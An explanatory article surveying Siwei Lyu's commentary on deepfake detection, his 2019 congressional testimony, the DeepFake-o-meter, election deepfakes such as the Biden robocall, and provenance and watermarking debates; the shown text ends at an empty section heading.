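# Siwei Lyu's public commentary on deepfakes, elections and disinformation

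## 2018–2019: from a blinking test to testimony in Congress

Siwei Lyu is a computer scientist in digital media forensics, which develops ways to tell authentic photographs, recordings and videos from altered ones. He was at the University at Albany when the first deepfakes appeared, and he later moved to the University at Buffalo. Since 2018 he has explained deepfakes to people outside the field in essays for The Conversation (a website where academics write for general readers), in press interviews and before Congress. His early message was mostly technical and fairly hopeful, that fakes have flaws computers can find. By the autumn of 2019 he was telling lawmakers that no single detection method would be enough and that he saw no end to the contest between forgers and detectors.

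A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen, usually with a real person's face or voice. The word began as the name of a Reddit account that posted face-swapped pornographic videos in late 2017. In his written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, Lyu (2019) divides deepfake videos into three kinds. Head puppetry animates a person's whole head to copy someone else's movements. Face swapping replaces the face in a video with a synthetic face of another person but keeps the original expressions. Lip syncing alters only the region around the mouth, so that the person seems to say words they never spoke.

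Lyu's early detection work depends on how face swapping operates. The forger trains a deep neural network on a large set of face images with varied expressions, angles and lighting. Lyu likens the trained network to a translation program that takes one person's expression and renders it on another person's face. A face detector finds the face in each video frame, and a second program marks landmarks such as the tips of the eyes, nose and mouth. The software uses these landmarks to warp the face to a standard size and position. The network then generates the new face in that standard form, and the software warps it back to fit the angle of the original head. When Lyu and two Albany colleagues made their own fakes, they kept only the patch between the eyebrows and the bottom of the mouth, and blurred its edge because a slight difference in colour otherwise made the join visible (Li, Chang and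 Lyu, 2018, *In Ictu Oculi*). The ears, hair and outline of the face still come from the original footage.

### The blinking test

Lyu began working on deepfakes in January 2018, after his former doctoral adviser at Dartmouth College pointed the problem out to him. He told the story that September on the UAlbany News Podcast, in *Detecting Deepfake Videos with Siwei Lyu*. His group got a copy of the face-swapping software, made many fakes with it and tried several small ideas for catching them, none of which worked. But the videos looked eerie, and after staring at one for a long time, the researchers realised that the face never blinked. They then found the same thing in their other fakes and in some from the internet.

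In *Detecting 'Deepfake' Videos in the Blink of an Eye*, his 2018 essay explaining the finding to general readers, Lyu traces the flaw to the training photographs. Healthy adults blink every 2 to 10 seconds, and each blink lasts 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Photographs seldom show a blink (Li and colleagues put the chance at about 7.5% for a random photograph), and people seldom publish the ones that do. A network trained on very few images of closed eyes rarely generates them.

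The test built on this uses cue-based detection, which looks for one specific flaw that a person can understand. The program finds the face in each frame, straightens it, crops the image to the eyes and estimates whether each eye is open or closed. It also takes earlier frames into account, since an eye that has just reopened will probably stay open for a moment, and then counts the blinks.

Lyu wrote in the essay that the method had reached "an over 95 percent detection rate", but no figure in the paper matches that. The paper's first test measured how well the program tells open eyes from closed ones, on videos containing 32 blinks. The program scored 0.99 for area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A network that judged each frame separately scored 0.98, and an older method based on the proportions of the eye scored 0.79. These scores do not measure how often each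 method recognises fakes.

Li, Chang and Lyu expanded the June 2018 preprint of *In Ictu Oculi* for publication, adding a comparison of 49 real clips with 49 fakes they had generated to match. The program counted 34.1 blinks a minute in the real clips and 3.4 in the fakes. Every fake fell below 10 blinks a minute, the rate the researchers took as the normal human average.

That is a big gap, but it does not give a detection rate. The clips averaged ten seconds, so a cut-off of 10 blinks a minute means fewer than two blinks per clip. A real speaker who blinks once every ten seconds, which Lyu's essay counts as healthy, would also fall below it, and Li and colleagues do not report how many of the real clips did. All 49 fakes came from the same program. Lyu may have based the 95% figure on another test, but he did not describe one in the essay. Verizon's *Media Forensics* later repeated the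 figure, relying on his statement.

Lyu wrote that the method was "not a permanent solution" and explained that forgers could defeat it by adding pictures of closed eyes to the training set or by training on video. In May 2018, a month before the preprint, *Deep Video Portraits* (Kim, Garrido et al., 2018) had already presented a system that copies an actor's blinks, gaze and head movements onto a video of someone else. IFLScience also mentioned a new algorithm with blinking in its coverage of Lyu's work. *Deep Video Portraits* described a research system, so the test still had some use against people with downloaded software. By June 2019, Lyu was writing that the latest generation of deepfakes had adapted.

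His political forecast was less accurate. In the same essay, he called it "almost certain" that deepfakes would appear during the 2018 midterm campaign and show candidates saying things or going places they had not. That December, Hwang (2018) wrote in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* that deepfakes had not appeared in the midterms. Tim Hwang was not neutral, since The Daily Beast recalls that he had arranged a wager that year on whether a significant deepfake would emerge before the year ended. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* reported only that no credible evidence showed deepfakes had affected the vote. An obscure fake in a local race is hard to rule out, but the spread Lyu expected did not happen. Campaigns did use this type of video later. During the 2026 midterm season, The American Prospect (2026) reports, the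 National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, reading his own old social media posts aloud.

### Warping, head direction and protective noise

Once forgers could add blinks, Lyu's group turned to the step where the software fits the new face onto the original head. In a second essay for The Conversation, in June 2019, he described the flaws the group had found, which he said "can't be fixed easily by the fakers".

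Deepfake software has to rotate, resize or stretch the face its network generates, because that face rarely matches the position of the head, the lighting or the distance to the camera. When this warping is crude, it leaves blurry borders and unnaturally smooth skin that anyone can notice. Lyu's group trained a program to detect the traces that subtler warping leaves in the pixels, which people miss.

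The other flaw appears when the person looks away from the camera. A real head turns as a single solid object, whereas face-swapping software makes a flat picture of a face and bends it towards the correct angle. Lyu's program therefore estimates where the nose points and, from the contour of the face, where the whole head points. The two estimates agree closely in real footage but often diverge in a deepfake, perhaps because the nose belongs to the synthetic patch and the contour to the original video.

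Both flaws result from generating a flat face in a standard pose and then bending it into place. A system that works differently need not leave either trace, and *Deep Video Portraits* had described one a year earlier. Kim and colleagues fit a three-dimensional model of the face to every frame, change its position, rotation and expression, and use a network to generate the complete picture, including the hair and upper body. Lyu's statement that deepfake algorithms could not yet fabricate faces in 3D was therefore too broad. It probably held for the free face-swapping programs of 2019, and it was reasonable to say that their users could "not easily" fix the flaws. The research system was harder to use for forgery because it needed a few minutes of footage of the target and a static background, and it gave no direct control over the torso.

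In the same essay, Lyu called detection "an arms race" and did not promise that the advantage would last. Detectors that look for flaws a person can name go out of date, and so do data-driven ones, in which a neural network trains on many real and fake examples and usually returns a score without a reason. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) built a data-driven detector that got near-perfect results on fakes current at the time. Its recall, the share of fakes it catches, dropped by over 30% on fakes made with techniques from six months later. By 2026, Lyu had concluded in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate".

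In the June 2019 essay, Lyu also proposed a defence that works before anyone makes a fake. Forgers collect training images by running face detectors on thousands of online photos and videos. Lyu's group found a way to mislead these detectors by adding invisible noise to a picture. The noise hides the real face from the detector and makes it find false ones elsewhere, such as in the background or clothing. The training set then contains fewer faces and more useless images, so the deepfake takes longer to make, is of lower quality and is easier to detect. Lyu imagined social media sites offering this protection whenever someone uploads a picture.

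In his testimony three months later, Lyu himself raised the main objection, that a determined forger can mark the target's face by hand in every frame. A minute of video at 25 frames a second would need 1,500 marks. That would be a serious obstacle for someone producing fakes of many people, but a government or campaign targeting one politician could finish in fifty minutes at two seconds a frame. The noise also doesn't protect pictures that are already online, and politicians have more of those than most people.

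### The House hearing

On September 26, 2019, Lyu testified before the investigations and oversight subcommittee of the House science committee. The other witnesses were Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Camille François of Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. After opening statements from the chair and the committee's senior Republican, attendees watched a recorded statement from Representative Michael Waltz, a former Green Beret, in which he said the chair had persuaded him to cheer for Navy's football team.

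Lyu's lab had made the recording, and he explained how at the hearing transcribed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Online Imposters and Disinformation* (2020). Representative Don Beyer had given the performance, and the lab left his voice unaltered. Waltz's office agreed to the demonstration but provided no footage, so the researchers searched the internet for half an hour and found one suitable YouTube video, about a minute long. Training and production took about eight hours on a computer that cost roughly $3,000, and ran automatically once someone had set a few parameters. Beyer asked the room to imagine that he had made Waltz call for the president's impeachment instead.

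The demonstration matched the three reasons for concern in Lyu's written testimony: AI had made fakes quicker to produce and better in quality, anyone could download the tools for free, and anyone with pictures online could become a target. His examples of possible harm were a fake of a politician released just before a vote, a fake of an executive that moves the stock market, and a pornographic video with a woman's face implanted in it.

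On detection he was more guarded than he had been in 2018. He told the subcommittee that the best methods did well on benchmark datasets, but that nobody had yet tested them on real-life deepfakes. He pointed to the upcoming Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest on which he was working with Facebook, according to the University at Albany (2019). He wrote that no single technique would be "the silver bullet" and that a solution might have to combine traces of the synthesis process, bodily signals such as blinking and heartbeat, and neural networks trained to spot fakes. The mention of blinking is a little odd, because three months earlier he had told the public that newer fakes had adapted. A later report in BBC Science Focus suggests that heartbeat has since become a doubtful cue too.

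In a footnote, Lyu urged Congress to regulate "the act instead of the tool". Much of the discussion at the time treated deepfakes as the product of generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network makes fakes and a second tries to catch them. But Lyu's lab had made the Waltz video with a variational autoencoder, a different design that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds a new image from it. A law written around GANs would therefore not have covered the fake that the members had just watched. The day before, the committee had approved a research bill on deepfakes whose title named only GANs, the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act.

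The remaining proposals concern government research funding. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded most work on detecting deepfakes, and Lyu wanted more civilian money through the National Science Foundation (NSF). Since the subject fitted none of the NSF's existing directorates, he suggested a new one for emerging technologies. He had a stake in this. In his witness disclosure form, Lyu (2019) listed $426,000 from DARPA's media forensics programme for 2016 to 2020 and a $50,000 research award from Google. That does not make his argument wrong, and Farid also asked for more forensics funding, at least as much as funding agencies spend on the programmes that make deepfakes possible.

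Lyu also proposed that the NSF review the ethics of grant proposals on dual-use technology, meaning technology with both harmful and beneficial applications, impose mandatory controls on the release of the resulting code, and require training in responsible research. His own lab did not release its deepfake software. He later took up the separate dilemma of whether detection code should be public. The plan's weakness is that grant conditions bind only people who take grants. The tools Lyu lists in another footnote are a program that once circulated on Reddit, three projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and a face-swapping app called ZAO. An NSF rule might have slowed the research that such tools draw on, but it could not have recalled code already in circulation.

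The chair, Mikie Sherrill, asked how likely it was, on a scale of 1 to 10, that a convincing deepfake video of a candidate would appear in the 2020 election cycle. Farid said five, partly to minimise his chances of being wrong. Lyu, who had been almost certain about the midterms a year before, would not give a number. He said the technical means were available to anyone, but whether somebody used them depended on other factors. He called the possibility "certainly substantial".

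Farid gave a better reason for doubt, which was that simple disinformation still worked. He expected a different problem first, that someone shown in a real video would call it a deepfake. Researchers call the advantage liars gain from such denials the liar's dividend. Lyu had voiced a related fear on the Albany podcast, where he said the worst outcome would be that "we stop trusting everything".

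The 2020 election bore out the doubts. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) starts from the finding that malicious political deepfakes did not affect the vote, and credits the many earlier warnings with preventing them. If that is right, warnings like Lyu's helped prevent what they predicted. But Farid's explanation accounts for the same outcome without the warnings, and the outcome alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

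The three witnesses agreed on much, including the need for more research, but they disagreed about where the problem lay. Farid argued that forensic technology would be useless unless companies such as Facebook and YouTube cooperated, and he blamed a business model that rewards attention whether or not the content is true. He also described a way to authenticate real pictures instead of detecting fakes, using camera software that signs a picture when it is taken so that anyone can later check whether it has changed. This is an early form of what the field now calls provenance. Lyu made no demands of the platforms in his written testimony, and he discussed watermarks and blockchain records only when Beyer asked about them. François disagreed more fundamentally with the hearing's premise. She said the most sophisticated operators she had studied tended to weaponize authentic material, and that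 what usually mattered was how a message spread and whom it reached. Even a perfect deepfake detector would not address that, and she asked instead for access to platform data.

Representative Andy Biggs asked what to tell a 13- or 14-year-old. Lyu said he often showed fake videos to his 12-year-old daughter, and that she had come to distrust any video he showed her. He offered this as a promising way to teach caution. Her reaction is also a small example of the outcome he had feared on the podcast, because a child who doubts every video is no better at telling real ones from fakes.

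Late in the hearing, Beyer asked whether there was any way out of the cat-and-mouse game. "I'm more pessimistic", Lyu replied. He explained that researchers in other fields work on a fixed problem, while his opponents respond to each new detection method by improving their own techniques. He concluded that steady investment was needed in detection, where spending had not kept up with the resources going into deepfakes.

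Lyu concedes at the end of his written testimony that the situation "may not turn out to be as severe as we are predicting now", but says it is better to be safe than sorry. This caveat proved more accurate than his warning for the next American election, but it was much less accurate for sexual deepfakes. The technology got its name from them, and in 2018 Lyu had listed pornography as one of the two things people were already using it for. Yet his testimony mentions harm to women only as a possible effect of fake videos.

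## 2020–2024: checking election fakes for reporters and the public

Lyu moved to the University at Buffalo in 2020 and set up its Media Forensics Lab. He had already spoken to Congress about what deepfakes might do to an election. By 2023, reporters, often close to deadline, were sending him pictures and recordings and asking whether they were AI-generated.

One request came from Agence France-Presse after Donald Trump's indictment in spring 2023. A conservative activist with two million followers on X had posted images of Joe Biden and Kamala Harris hugging in the White House to celebrate. Lyu ran the images through several detection algorithms, but the evidence he gave the agency was a visible flaw, as Dinki recounts in *Journalists turn to AI expert Lyu to spot deepfakes* (2023). Harris's hand seemed to have six fingers. Check Your Fact's *Do These Images Show Joe Biden and Kamala Harris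 Celebrating Donald Trump's* (2023) also cites the extra finger, and adds that no credible outlet had reported a celebration and that a White House spokesperson denied it.

By that November, the lab was getting requests from newsrooms every week. It trains its algorithms on tens of thousands of real and fake samples, but Lyu and his students also inspect every item by eye, because people and software miss different things. In a viral deepfake of Senator Rand Paul at the Capitol in a red bathrobe, the algorithms flagged the badly spliced steps but missed Paul's oddly curved thumb. The lab reports whether it found evidence of generative AI, but never declares an item real or fake.

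Six fingers were good evidence of an AI-generated image in 2023, but they can mislead people who check nothing else. After the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024, some people decided that the famous photograph of him raising his fist was AI-generated because they saw six fingers in it. O'Rourke (2024) explains in *No, this isn't an AI-generated photo of Trump raising his fist* that the sixth finger comes from an altered copy and the original shows five. Two months later, odd-looking hands raised doubts about a genuine photograph of relatives of Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, supporting Trump. Lead Stories' *People's Hands in Walz's for Trump Image Do Not Prove Image Was* (2024) attributes the hands' appearance to factors such as the camera angle. Its reporters ran the picture through several detectors, including the public one built by Lyu's lab, and none indicated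 AI. They also spoke to a cousin of Walz who recognised the people in it.

### The DeepFake-o-meter

The DeepFake-o-meter is a free, open-source website that runs a file through several detectors and shows each score. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) described the first version, which handled only video, in *DeepFake-o-meter*. A rebuilt version began taking submissions in November 2023 and also accepts images and audio. Lyu wanted people to be able to check files without having to find an expert like him, since a fake can spread widely before he answers an email.

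A user creates an account and uploads a file. The site lists the detectors suited to that type of media, and the user picks one or more. Each detector runs separately, taking about 30 seconds for an image or audio clip and 90 for a video, and returns a percentage. *DeepFake-O-Meter v2.0* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 detectors: six for images, seven for video and five for audio. Lyu's face-warping detector from 2019 is among them.

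Each percentage reflects how closely the file resembles the fakes, as opposed to the real examples, in that detector's training data. A score of 70% therefore does not mean that seven out of ten such files are fake, and Ju and colleagues warn that a score is not "a deterministic result". Disagreement between detectors is normal because their training data differ greatly. Three of the six image detectors had trained only on pictures from GANs, an older kind of generator, though two of these were meant to work on newer kinds as well. Five of the video detectors look for face swaps and two for lip syncing.

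This is also why the site gives no overall verdict. In University at Buffalo's *UB's DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024), Lyu complains that other tools return one answer, which could be biased, and do not disclose the algorithm behind it. His site links to each detector's paper and code and leaves the decision to the user. That is more honest than presenting a single score with confidence, but it leaves the hardest part to users who are poorly prepared for it. Someone who gets 2%, 40% and 100% for the same clip has to work out which detector to believe, and the source code won't help much on deadline.

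Early use was modest, with 445 people submitting 4,091 tasks between February 8 and June 1, 2024, and visitors coming from 98 countries. By September, the number of tasks submitted since the previous November had passed 6,300. Users can let the lab keep their files for research. Lyu values these files because detectors otherwise train mostly on datasets compiled by researchers.

Users already suspected nearly 90% of the uploaded files of being fake. That makes the site a useful source of circulating fakes, although somebody still has to establish whether each file is fake. It also means the site mainly serves people who are already doubtful, since a voter who believes a fake has no reason to upload it.

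### The Biden robocall

The best-known test case was a phone call that voters received before New Hampshire's presidential primary on January 23, 2024, in which a voice that sounded like Biden's told them to save their vote for November. A political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording, which took him 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

That March, PolitiFact, the fact-checking site owned by the Poynter Institute, got a copy from the state attorney general, tried it on four free tools and reported the results in Tuquero (2024), *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*. The DeepFake-o-meter gave a 69.7% likelihood that the voice was AI-generated. AI or Not, a commercial tool, rated it "likely human", and a third tool, PlayHT, returned an error. The fourth was a classifier from ElevenLabs, the company whose software the magician had used, and it gave only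 a 2% chance that the clip came from ElevenLabs. The security firm Pindrop said it had got 84% from the same classifier, but it is not known whether Pindrop used the same file. Lyu suggested that compressing an audio file can destroy the traces that detectors look for.

PolitiFact reported only one figure, 69.7%, from a site built to show several, so readers cannot tell from it whether other detectors agreed. News outlets have also used the site to check a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskiy, surrendering to Russia, according to the University at Buffalo.

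In the university's September announcement, Lyu said that "we do not make strong claims about the uploaded content", which fits how his lab writes its own reports. The rest of the announcement was less careful. It called the DeepFake-o-meter the "most accurate" of the four tools that PolitiFact had tried, based on one recording. Since that recording was fake, a program that labeled everything fake would have beaten them all. PolitiFact's test did not measure how often the tools labeled genuine files as fake. The site did not raise a false alarm on the Walz photograph, but that is only one case.

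### What Lyu told the public to look and listen for

Lyu has continued to give people cues they can check themselves. For video, he suggested in The Markup's *Deepfakes* (2024) watching whether the lips close on sounds such as B and P, as they must in real speech. For photographs, he named six-fingered hands, eyes that look in different directions and a person standing in the sun without a shadow in Futurum Careers' *Professor Siwei Lyu*, a podcast recorded around the time of the robocall. For audio, he suggested listening for missing background noise and for the small sounds people make between words, such as breathing or licking their lips.

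The audio advice was soon outdated. *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, a later test of detectors in The New York Times, describes ElevenLabs voices with breaths, pauses and shifting intonation. The background-noise cue was already doubtful for the robocall, because AI or Not's chief executive blamed the tool's wrong answer on the amount of noise in the recording. A listener who took noise as a sign of a real call could have made the same mistake. Lyu had already seen blinking stop being a reliable cue.

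His other advice does not depend on flaws in the software, so it also works against a perfect fake or a human impersonator. He told people to slow down, ask where a recording came from and check whether an independent source supports it. If a relative phones and sounds a little off, they should hang up and call the relative back. If a voice on the phone says they can't vote, they should look up the rules.

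Lyu also makes deepfakes for teaching. In one, the Buffalo Bills quarterback Josh Allen gives a press conference about a game his team lost in reality but won "in this universe created by artificial intelligence". ChatGPT wrote the words, one free program cloned the voice and another matched the lips to it. The lab added a news article about the victory, with an AI-generated photograph and an invented reporter who had his own account on X. Anyone with a browser could have used the same tools. Asked what kept him up at night, Lyu named this harmless project, because a set of fakes that support one another is much harder to check quickly than a single video. His students also learn detection by making deepfakes, on the principle that learning to make better ones helps people catch them.

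He wants government and the media to lead education for the wider public, especially older people and children. In University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu Consulted about Deepfakes from "Historical" to Breaking News*, he said children may start using AI "without knowing the limits". On the Futurum podcast he gave the example of someone imitating a parent's voice and asking a teenager to meet them somewhere. His projects include Deception Awareness and Resilience Training for the National Science Foundation, and by 2023 he was developing tools to help older people and children spot deceptions online. He told Congress in 2019 that his daughter distrusted videos in general, which is a reason to measure whether students also recognise what is real.

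### What happened in the 2024 elections

On the same podcast, Lyu called deepfakes "truly a serious issue" for elections and thought it very likely that they could influence opinions.

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland, published *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* in 2025. The report found 215 incidents of generative AI use across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year, with at least one incident in 80% of those countries. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of the incidents and foreign actors a fifth, while 46% had no known source. About 69% were described as harmful.

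CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* wrongly treats all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation. The panel counted every reported political use of generative AI, including voter targeting and helpful uses. Because it relied on media reports, it probably missed incidents in countries with little press coverage, and its "harmful" label reflects how those reports portrayed an incident. IPIE (2025) says in its press release that the effect on any particular election is hard to measure.

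In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a database kept by the magazine WIRED and found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, had openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the remaining cases were financial scams. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making content similar to the deceptive cases without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. A voice impersonator could have recorded the Biden robocall.

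More broadly, they argue that getting false content to people has always been harder than making it, and that it mostly persuades those who already agree with it. This answers fears about a single video well. It answers Lyu's Josh Allen scenario less completely, because there AI makes it easy to produce a whole set of supporting evidence, though that evidence still needs an audience.

Lyu gave a similar explanation after the vote, telling PolitiFact in December 2024 that AI's power over the election had faded partly because there were other ways to gain influence (Tuquero, 2024, *Not the AI election*). Farid had said much the same at the 2019 hearing. Safeguards may also have helped. Meta and OpenAI said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of leading politicians. But *Generative Propaganda* (2025) points to fraudulent deepfakes elsewhere that observers considered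 influential.

### Wilde's objection

Gavin Wilde, a former National Security Council official who worked on election security, questions the focus on technology. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to tell from genuine recordings, but argues for "institutional, rather than digital, backstops", meaning things people can rely on when they cannot take someone's word. Recordings have long served this purpose, since a tape can contradict a politician who denies a remark. Lyu's field responds to faked recordings with better software to test them, while Wilde prefers to rely more on institutions, policy and law.

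In the podcast *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025), Wilde discussed the long record of fakery in audiovisual media and what did or did not happen in the 2024 elections. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote had already made a related argument in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023). He holds that manipulated photographs provide important precedents, and that deepfakes look much less worrying once we recognise how far our trust in recordings depends on social norms.

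Several of Lyu's cases support Wilde's view. A White House denial and the absence of news reports gave reason to doubt the Biden and Harris images without any detector, and a cousin could identify the family in the Walz photograph. Lyu also told the Futurum podcast that the news media were the line of defence in elections, so he and Wilde disagree less than their fields suggest.

Two remarks Lyu made in 2023 bear on Wilde's argument, though he was not responding to it. In the first, he worried about fakes that nobody can debunk "in a short period of time". Institutions are often slow to respond. US regulators banned AI-generated voices in robocalls on February 8, 2024, sixteen days after the New Hampshire primary. In 2023, a fake image of a bombed Pentagon set off a stock-market sell-off before anyone had debunked it, although prices soon recovered. Fast detection is useful in such cases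 if the detectors are right, but only one of the four tools PolitiFact tried on the New Hampshire robocall flagged it as probably AI-generated.

His second remark was that deepfakes "muddle the water" and may leave people doubting that anything is real. The evidence for this is mixed. *Can AI influence election outcomes?* summarises a study in which researchers found that AI had only a marginal effect on results in 2024, but that manipulated content helped to create "a widespread climate of mistrust". But the R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* reports that the share of US voters who thought the election was well run rose from 59% in 2020 to 88% in 2024. That counts against a general collapse of trust, though voters could be satisfied with how the election was run and still not know whether to believe a video.

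## 2024: why Lyu says detection is not enough

In June 2024, while reporters were sending his lab election fakes to check, Lyu published two articles on why better detectors would not solve the problem. *DeepFake the menace* (2024) is a position paper in a cybersecurity journal. Much of it was probably written in 2023, since it describes Apple's Vision Pro headset as due late that year. *Wrestling with the deepfakes* (2024) makes the same case more briefly for Open Access Government, a policy website. The site marks the article as a "Commercial Profile", which usually means sponsored content.

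Several of his reasons concern accuracy. Social platforms compress files to save bandwidth, and he had already named compression as a problem for detectors when PolitiFact tested tools on the Biden robocall. A forger can also make changes that are too small for a viewer to notice but designed to make the detector give a wrong answer. Detectors pick up biases from their training data, and Lyu warns that the resulting errors could disproportionately affect marginalised communities.

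Lyu would still object to a detector that was always right. Detectors usually provide no explanation for their results, and they can examine a deepfake only after someone has made it, when it may already have spread. The results also don't show who made the fake, with what tool or why. He also expects AI to become a routine part of honest media, for example in video compression and avatars. If most media is partly synthetic and harmless, knowing that AI produced a file won't help much in judging whether anyone is lying.

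Lyu cites the 2020 Deepfake Detection Challenge, which he had mentioned to Congress, as an example of the gap between the laboratory and real use. The best entry was about 85% accurate on the contest's synthesized data but only 65% on the test set. If half the test videos were real, guessing would have scored 50%. The result is six years old and does not describe current detectors, though in 2025 Richings and colleagues also found a large drop in accuracy.

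### Triage and evidence

Lyu separates two uses of detectors, triage and evidence. In triage, a platform or newsroom screens many files and picks out a few for closer inspection. The detector has to be fast and accurate and need little human help, so developers usually choose a data-driven one. A detector used for evidence has to support its result with something a person can understand, which favours cue-based methods.

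One such cue is the reflection in the eyes. The bright spots on the two corneas usually match in a photograph of a real person, because both eyes face the same scene, but they often differ in faces made by GANs. A reporter or a court can see the mismatch, but only if the picture shows the eyes in high resolution. Forgers can also read about the cue and train their software to remove the flaw, as they did with blinking. Lyu suggests using both kinds of detector in sequence, the first to triage files and the second to provide evidence about those that remain.

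An example shows why the second step matters. The numbers are invented and are not Lyu's. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 files to a platform and 1% are fake. The platform's detector correctly identifies 95% of the fakes and 95% of the genuine files.

- Of the 10,000 fakes, the detector flags 9,500 and misses 500.
- Of the 990,000 genuine files, it wrongly flags 5%, or 49,500.
- It therefore flags 59,000 files in all, of which only about 16% are fake.

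If the platform deleted everything the detector flagged, it would remove about five genuine files for every fake. Checking each flagged file for two minutes would take nearly 2,000 hours. The same detector's flags are correct much more often when people send in only files they already doubt, as they mostly do with Lyu's DeepFake-o-meter. If half of those files are fake, 95% of the flags are correct.

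### The cost curve

Lyu thinks the bleakest predictions about deepfakes assume that convincing fakes are cheap and that people cannot tell them from real media, and that few researchers have tested either assumption. He disputes the first by citing the cost of training the model behind ChatGPT, which he puts at more than $12 million. This is a weak objection, because the developer pays for the training and a forger needs only the finished tool. The Biden robocall, for example, cost a dollar to make. Lyu disputes the second by saying that an alert person can spot a fake given enough time and context.

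In his graph, the horizontal axis shows how long an average person who is not looking for fakes takes to notice one, and the vertical axis shows what the fake costs to produce, in dollars per hour. The line is S-shaped. On the left, it is low and nearly flat because off-the-shelf tools can mass-produce fakes good enough to get past someone scrolling through posts. In the middle, the cost climbs steeply because a fake that has to survive a longer look can't contain the obvious flaws that easy tools tend to leave. On the right, the line flattens again at a high cost. Here, a skilled forger has built the fakes from carefully chosen material and cleaned them up by hand, and an average viewer is unlikely to catch them in any reasonable time.

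Lyu says the curve is "not based on actual data". It is a hypothesis drawn from his experience, and he asks researchers to test it with user studies. His explanation is also a little inconsistent, because he defines the horizontal axis for a viewer who suspects nothing but explains the steep middle part by saying that viewers there are more likely to be aware of deepfakes and look longer.

Lyu says that progress in generative AI lowers and flattens the curve, while countermeasures push it up. Regulation and content moderation raise the forger's costs, as do methods that obstruct the making of a fake or trace its source. Education and detectors work on the other axis by helping people notice a fake sooner.

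If the curve is roughly right, education has a limit that Lyu does not discuss. If a course halves the time people need to notice a fake, a forger who wants ten seconds of belief must make a fake that would once have lasted twenty. If twenty seconds falls on the steep part of the curve, the longer-lasting fake is much more expensive to make. On the flat left part, where Lyu places mass production, it costs almost nothing extra.

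### Tracing and obstruction

Tracing, which researchers call model attribution, means working out which generator made a fake. Many methods train a classifier to sort fakes by the model that produced them. According to Lyu, a publicly available tool would point investigators to the people who downloaded it, a slightly modified one would suggest some skill, and an entirely new one would suggest a forger with significant resources. But a popular free program may have so many users that identifying it hardly narrows the search, and the forger's motive remains unknown.

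Obstruction aims to keep forgers from making good deepfakes. The invisible noise that Lyu proposed in 2019 misled the programs that find faces in pictures. A later method he describes disrupts the next step, in which software marks the eyes, nose and mouth, so that the forger's program can't locate the face to swap. Another method hides traces in pictures before a forger collects the pictures to train a model. The traces carry over into any deepfake the model makes, and an investigator can extract them as proof of forgery.

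These defences depend on the forger needing many pictures of the target. Lyu's list of deepfake types includes face animation, which turns a single photograph into a moving face, and he names a phone app that does it. A forger with such a tool needs only one unprotected picture to get around the defences.

### Watermarks, signed records and the liar's dividend

A watermark is a signal, often invisible, embedded in a file so that people can check its origin later. Lyu mostly discusses watermarking authentic media to show that a picture is genuine, while governments have concentrated on marking the output of AI systems. In either case, a missing watermark proves little, because an unmarked picture may be a real photograph from an old camera or a fake from a generator that adds no mark.

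In *Beyond Watermarks* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2024), Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, describe the weaknesses of watermarking AI output. Developers who adapt a model can usually remove its watermark, which for the popular image generator Stable Diffusion meant disabling one line of code. Forgers can also add a false watermark to a real picture to make genuine evidence look AI-made. Klyman and DiResta still think watermarks are worth pursuing because they make casual misuse a little harder.

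Lyu's other way to authenticate real media is "controlled capture". Software extracts identifying features from the original and stores them in a secure place, such as a protected server or a blockchain, for later comparison. He names the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, among the groups supporting authentication. Its technical standard usually attaches the record to the file itself:

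1. A camera or editing program writes a record of where the file came from, which can include the device, the time and any edits.
2. The program computes a hash of the content, a short code that changes if the content changes, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a private cryptographic key. A certificate identifies the signer and supplies the matching public key.
4. Later, anyone's software can check the signature and compute the hash again. If someone has altered the picture or the record since the signing, the check fails.

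A compatible editing program can add a new signed record that refers to the previous one, so the file carries its own history.

However, the record is easy to lose. Anyone can strip it out or take a screenshot, and the resulting file looks like one that never had a record. Controlled capture handles this better because it keeps the reference copy elsewhere, but it covers only media that someone registered. A valid signature shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. A signing camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen playing a deepfake.

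Provenance does have one advantage over detection, in countering the liar's dividend. Lyu thinks that few deepfakes have long-lasting effects, and that the loss of trust in genuine recordings is the more fundamental harm. If a politician calls a real recording fake, a detector is little help, because failing to find traces of AI doesn't prove that none was used. A signed record made at the time of recording is much stronger evidence. But if the public comes to expect such records, a liar can dismiss a genuine recording that lacks one, and most bystanders who film something important will not have thought to sign their footage.

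### Labels and open tools

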